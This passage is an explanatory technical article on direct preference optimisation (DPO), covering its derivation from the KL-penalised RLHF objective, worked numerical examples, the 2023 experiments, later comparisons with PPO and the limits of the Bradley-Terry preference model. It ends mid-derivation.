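# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its reliance on log-probability ratios

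## What problem was DPO built to solve?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate network to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO replaces the scoring network with a score based on the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer.

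### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trains a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt and any answer so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Models that generate text one token at a time in this way are called autoregressive.

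The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that position,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and, given that token, gives the second a probability of 0.2. The answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, hence the symbol $\pi$, and "policy" has become the usual name for the model being trained.

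Computing the probability of one given answer takes little computation, but summing over all possible answers is infeasible. Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuations of only 24 tokens, and their vocabulary allows about $10^{113}$ of them.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Logarithms help because they turn the product into a sum:

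$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For the two-token answer, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities are about −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to a log-probability of about −2.3. For the 100-token answer, the sum is about −69, still an ordinary number. Logarithms also turn division into subtraction. If two models each give a probability to the same answer, the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, or log-ratio, is one log-probability minus the other.

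### Why imitation was not enough

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This model can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced the right name and then went on to write about executive orders, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties.

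The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Good demonstrations are expensive, and imitation has a more basic flaw. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice among synonyms, and it raises the probability of careless demonstrations along with careful ones. Rafailov and colleagues add that even accurate imitation can be undesirable. A model should learn that half of all people hold some misconception, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers.

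Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so researchers collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that a person preferred and one that they rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma", while the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check recent sources.

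In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for marks out of ten instead of comparisons, but gave this up. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as the model's output changed, and when most marks clustered around 7 and 8, simple strategies could get past the quality checks. Their experiments on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores, even though scores would seem to carry more information.

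Comparisons are still noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Any formula that links preferences to quality therefore has to be probabilistic.

### Stage one: fitting a reward model

The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for how good the answer is, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards:

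$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can be used to infer differences in reward but not its absolute level. The formula is an assumption about how people choose.

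Nobody observes the rewards directly, so RLHF estimates them with a network, the explicit reward model. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

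where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. A pair in which the preferred answer scores 2 points higher contributes a loss of about 0.13. If the preferred answer scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues also used cross-validation to test how well reward models generalise to new labellers. The models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, but they still leave many wrong scores in the next stage of training.

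### Stage two: reinforcement learning under a penalty

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The expected reward is the average score of the answers the policy generates. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model, usually the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the penalty.

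The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In words, it is the average log-ratio between the two policies over answers drawn from the policy in training:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

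The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, this change improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.037. The order of the two policies matters, because swapping them gives a divergence of about 0.51.

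In practice, people estimate the sum over all answers from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual estimate, which subtracts the reference policy's log-probability from the policy's own at each token of a sampled answer and multiplies the difference by beta. RLHF therefore already used the log-ratio before DPO gave it a larger role.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimising policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, then asking labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The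 penalty also discourages the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded positive sentiment alone, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A bug in the same project shows what each of the two terms does. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model still produced fluent English, all of it the sexually explicit kind that labellers had been told to rate lowest.

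### What the reinforcement-learning stage costs

RLHF worked. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The problem was the effort RLHF required, most of it in the second stage.

The objective depends on answers sampled from the policy, and each token is a discrete draw, so gradients cannot be backpropagated through the sampling in the ordinary way. The standard workaround is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples a batch of answers, scores them, raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Then it samples again from the updated policy.

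This sampling takes time. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a task but ran PPO on two million sampled answers. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (*Efficient RLHF*, 2023) timed PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that inference, which means running the networks without updating them, took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds per sample.

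PPO also uses at least four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect for a prompt so that the algorithm can judge whether a response did better than that. The policy and the critic both learn, and a network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of about 280 GB for PPO, against 126 GB for supervised fine-tuning, before counting the intermediate values that each training step produces. Santacroce and colleagues got PPO below the memory of full supervised fine-tuning by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, so memory is probably the weakest of the complaints about PPO. The critic still adds to training time, however. In the runs that *Unlocking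 the Critic* (2026) reports, updating it took 151 of the 582 seconds in a typical PPO step.

Sensitivity to settings is harder to quantify, but the reports of it are consistent. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, and for some experiments they had to adjust beta continually during training. Santacroce and colleagues found that standard PPO on StackExchange questions taught the model to repeat its answers, and the trained model won fewer comparisons than the one they had started from. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that rescaling the rewards steadied the updates but also led to a gradual decline in the model late in training.

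### What DPO's authors set out to remove

These difficulties kept many groups from using RLHF. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF openly, and most models described as "aligned" had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Rafailov and colleagues kept the existing training objective of high reward under a KL penalty, along with the preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model. They wanted to drop the explicit reward model, the critic, the sampling of answers during training and most of the tuning. They replaced these with a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, using beta times the log-ratio as the score of an answer. Ordinary gradient training can minimise this loss, and it needs only two networks, the policy and the frozen reference policy.

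"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters and reported good results with almost no tuning. Other groups found it harder to use. According to Lambert, people took until about autumn 2023 to work out the right data and settings, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought DPO into wide use.

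## How does a ratio of probabilities replace the reward model?

The second stage of RLHF trains a policy to maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty. PPO approaches the optimal policy through many rounds of sampling, but a short formula gives it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. They could then train the policy directly with the loss normally used to train a reward model.

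### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that the reward of every answer is known. Because the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both parts of the RLHF objective fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$:

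$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right].$$

The denominator gives each answer a positive weight, which is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These weights don't usually add up to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function, $Z(x)$, and the resulting distribution is $\pi^*$:

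$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

The partition function depends on the prompt, the rewards, the reference policy and beta, but not on $\pi$, so no choice of policy can change it. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

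This result is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to work on robot control from 2007, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived it for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior belief, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence and $\pi^*$ as the updated belief. They also explain that the KL penalty matters even when the reward measures quality perfectly, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

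### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The weight of A is $0.5 \times e^1$, or about 1.36. The three weights add up to about 3.78, which is $Z$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. B becomes more probable than A because its higher reward outweighs its lower reference probability.

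The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.53 and a KL penalty of 0.21, which leaves about 1.33. The reference policy has an expected reward of 1.1 and no penalty. Always giving the best answer, B, would yield a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.20, which leaves 0.80. Beta controls this trade-off. At a beta of 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, close to those of the reference policy. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal probability of B is about 99.99%.

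DPO relies on the last column. The log-ratio of B is 1.00 higher than that of A and 2.00 higher than that of C, and both gaps match the differences in reward. Each log-ratio is 1.33 lower than the corresponding reward, and 1.33 is the logarithm of $Z$. Anyone with access to the two policies could therefore work out every difference in reward from the probabilities alone.

### How the partition function drops out

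The same relation holds for any number of answers and any beta. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The obstacle is the partition function $Z(x)$, because summing over all possible answers is infeasible. Sampling doesn't help much when beta is small, because $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers from the reference policy, and a few rare, high-reward answers dominate that average. With a beta of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's contribution by about 22,000. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate at this beta would take about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

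Preference pairs avoid the problem. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it disappears on subtraction:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

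In the example, the rewards and the log-ratios both give a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, that a person prefers B to A. The cancellation also works for rankings of three or more answers under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.

The partition function does not cancel when each answer has its own score and no partner, because there is no second reward to subtract. Matrenok and colleagues change the reward, replacing an answer's score with its quantile, which is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the partition function becomes a known constant, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. Estimating the quantiles requires generating and scoring extra reference answers before training.

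### The DPO loss

The formula for the preference probability contains the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Its score for an answer is beta times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

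The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward replacing the network's score $r_\phi$. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every log-ratio and margin is zero, and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of a preferred answer has risen from −40 to −38, while that of the rejected answer has fallen from −42 to −45. The log-ratios are 2 and −3. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss for this pair is about 0.47.

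The computation needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models. The reference policy never changes, so its two log-probabilities can come from a single pass over the data before training. Rafailov and colleagues published a loss function with fewer than ten lines of working code.

Rearranging the terms shows what kind of policy the loss favours. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum as a statement about the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers: the optimal policy's gap equals the reference policy's gap plus the difference in reward divided by beta. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, remove the reward as well:

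$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first, the odds in favour of the first are 1.5 to 1. The optimal policy's probability ratio for the two answers is these odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At a beta of 1, the first answer is 1.5 times as likely as the second. At 0.1, it is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely, so a small beta turns a modest majority into a strong preference.

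Other groups were trying to avoid reinforcement learning at about the same time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods, all of which compare answers by the policy's own log-probabilities, with no reference policy in the ranking term. One, SLiC-HF, penalises the policy unless the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed amount, and adds a term that keeps good answers likely. DPO uses the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, so an answer gets no credit for having been probable to begin with. A short, common phrase such as "I don't know" may have a high log-probability under both policies, and its implicit reward is then close to zero.

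### Does the ratio limit which rewards DPO can learn?

An explicit reward model can give any number to any answer, but an implicit reward is constrained because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. If the policy makes one answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, at least one other answer must become less probable, so the implicit rewards for a prompt can never all be positive. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this constraint excludes nothing that affects either the preferences or the optimal policy.

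Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the three answers above are equivalent to rewards of 101, 102 and 100. Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, so RLHF can use any of them. The policy is the same because adding $f(x)$ multiplies every weight and their sum $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels when each weight is divided by $Z(x)$.

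The theorem concerns whole classes of equivalent rewards. If beta is positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability above zero, each class contains exactly one reward function of the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives another reward in the same class, because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula, this new reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 become −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33.

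To prove that there is only one such function, suppose that two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both give rewards of this form in the same class. Then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every answer. Summing over all answers gives 1 on the left and $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ on the right, so $f(x)$ is zero and the two policies are the same.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this argument for rewards that apply to each beginning of an answer. Two such rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The single representative of each class of equivalent rewards is beta times the log-ratio for the next token.

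Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the log-ratio without starting from RLHF. They divide a target policy's probabilities by those of the reference policy and rescale the results to add up to one. This distribution describes what the reference policy would have to learn to become the target. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to beta times the logarithm of this distribution, then the log-ratio is, up to a constant, the only reward formula with which preference training recovers the target policy. On synthetic data built to satisfy this condition, DPO ended up closer to the target than four other losses did. That test checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about human preferences. Won and colleagues also report that real instruction-following datasets fit the condition better than they fit the simpler assumption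 that preferences directly mirror the target policy.

These results describe what the log-ratio can represent, but training may not achieve it. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a network with a limited number of parameters cannot do this, and Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence with RLHF also depends on the quality of the reference policy.

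### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the margin contains only the policy's own. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

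(The appendix to the DPO paper prints the two rewards inside $\sigma$ in the opposite order. That is a slip, and the version in the main text is correct.)

The second bracket pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. This reliably widens the gap between the two, but it does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable.

The factor $\sigma(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales each pair's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when every margin is zero. A pair ranked correctly with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of about 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight, where it determines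 how far a pair must move from its starting point before its contribution fades.

Dropping the weight leaves a method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones regardless of how far they have already moved. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can always improve by making a rejected answer even less likely. Rejected answers are mostly ordinary English, so lowering their probability without limit damages the model's general ability to write. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts. For a post about a girlfriend who hadn't replied to some messages, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They left unlikelihood training out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless. They printed only two of these outputs, which is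 too few to show how often the failure happens. The missing weight is still a convincing explanation, since it is the main difference between this method and DPO.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, each with a different model: GPT-2-large for film reviews, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters for summaries, and Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters for dialogue. The largest had about a thirtieth as many parameters as GPT-3. The researchers set beta to 0.1 for most runs and 0.5 for summaries.

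For the film reviews, the model had to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the researchers used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening. Because they had the true reward, they could measure directly how well each method solved the RLHF objective. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, recording the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores during training. Since DPO and PPO pursue the same objective, this result suggests that PPO optimised it poorly. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper, but it comes from the smallest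 model and the easiest task.

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, hurt PPO much more than DPO. At the highest temperatures, PPO's performance could drop to the level of the original GPT-J.

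Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, then compared summaries from DPO and PPO. They preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so DPO's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. When GPT-4 compared the two methods, its choices depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would put PPO ahead. When the prompt also asked for concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and used the second prompt for their main results. The volunteers agreed with one another 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4.

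The researchers also tested the trained models on a different kind of text, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO still did better even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels. Both models lost most of their comparisons with the human-written summaries.

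The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. It used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. No fine-tuned model was available as a reference policy, so the researchers made one by training Pythia on the preferred replies. GPT-4 rated DPO's replies above the dataset's preferred ones, which no other computationally efficient method achieved. DPO also matched or beat a procedure that generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers used this procedure as a rough stand-in for PPO because the only PPO model they tried, a publicly available one, performed no better than Pythia without fine-tuning.

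GPT-4 also misjudged at least one of these dialogues. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 instead chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", as the accurate one.

DPO has not kept its lead in later work with larger models and better-tuned reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) improved PPO with larger batches and several other changes. It then beat DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to programming contests and used models of up to 34 billion parameters. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two ways. With a fixed set of pairs, as in the original method, the model won 53.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test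 of how well models follow instructions. When the policy kept generating new answers for a reward model to rank, the model won 83.1% with the same loss, compared with 75.2% for GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic. Much of the original method's shortfall therefore seems to come from the fixed data, and the log-ratio loss can compete with GRPO when training includes sampling and a reward model.

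## What does DPO assume about human preferences?

DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model to link preferences to rewards, so it has the same weaknesses as that model. Some human preferences violate the model's assumptions. Even when preferences fit the model, typical datasets have only one label per pair, and on such data the DPO loss still pushes the policy towards an extreme.

### One reward per answer

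Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B).$$

DPO assumes that each answer has a single reward, whichever answer it is compared with, so log-odds must add up along a chain of comparisons. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 each time. The odds of A against C must then be 9 to 1, meaning 90% of people prefer A. If only 80% do, no choice of rewards fits all three figures, even though the majorities consistently rank A above B and B above C.

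Cycles break the model more severely. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $t$. Adding the three log-odds gives

$$3\log\frac{t}{1-t} = [r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0,$$

so $t$ must be 1/2. Any other value contradicts the model, as *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) points out.

A single person can have cyclic preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A group can have them even when every member is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses it to explain cycles in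 the choices of language models. When language models judge long answers, such cycles occur in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, according to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026). Those figures are weak evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles.

DPO still returns a policy when preferences form a cycle. If the three pairs above appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the optimal policy is the same as the reference policy. A general preference model, such as the one that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, can represent a cycle because it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers.

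### How DPO averages over disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry fit implicitly combines their views by Borda count. In this voting method, an answer earns a point from a voter for every answer the voter ranks below it.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B has the highest total even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the dataset covers all pairs equally, the fitted rewards imply that 58% prefer B to A. With equal reference probabilities and a beta of 0.1, DPO's optimal policy makes B about 21 times as likely as A. B is a defensible compromise because nobody ranks it last, but a developer who expected DPO to follow the majority would be wrong.

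Pairwise labels can also hide the disagreement completely. If half of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise data is not enough to identify the different types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

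The comparison with Borda has limits, according to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026). Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people on average rank four answers to each of 1,399 prompts. For one prompt, they calculated that adding an annotator who ranked an answer first would lower that answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. This happens because the new annotator also ranks the other answers, which changes their fitted rewards, and a beta of 0.1 magnifies the changes. The example depends on a reference policy that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With a uniform reference policy, they found only negligible effects of this kind. They also proved that moving an answer up in an existing annotator's ranking never lowers its probability under DPO.

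### When every label agrees

Even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a small dataset may not. Suppose $n$ people compare two answers and $k$ of them prefer the first. With $m$ for the margin between the two answers, the DPO loss is

$$-k\log\sigma(m) - (n-k)\log\sigma(-m).$$

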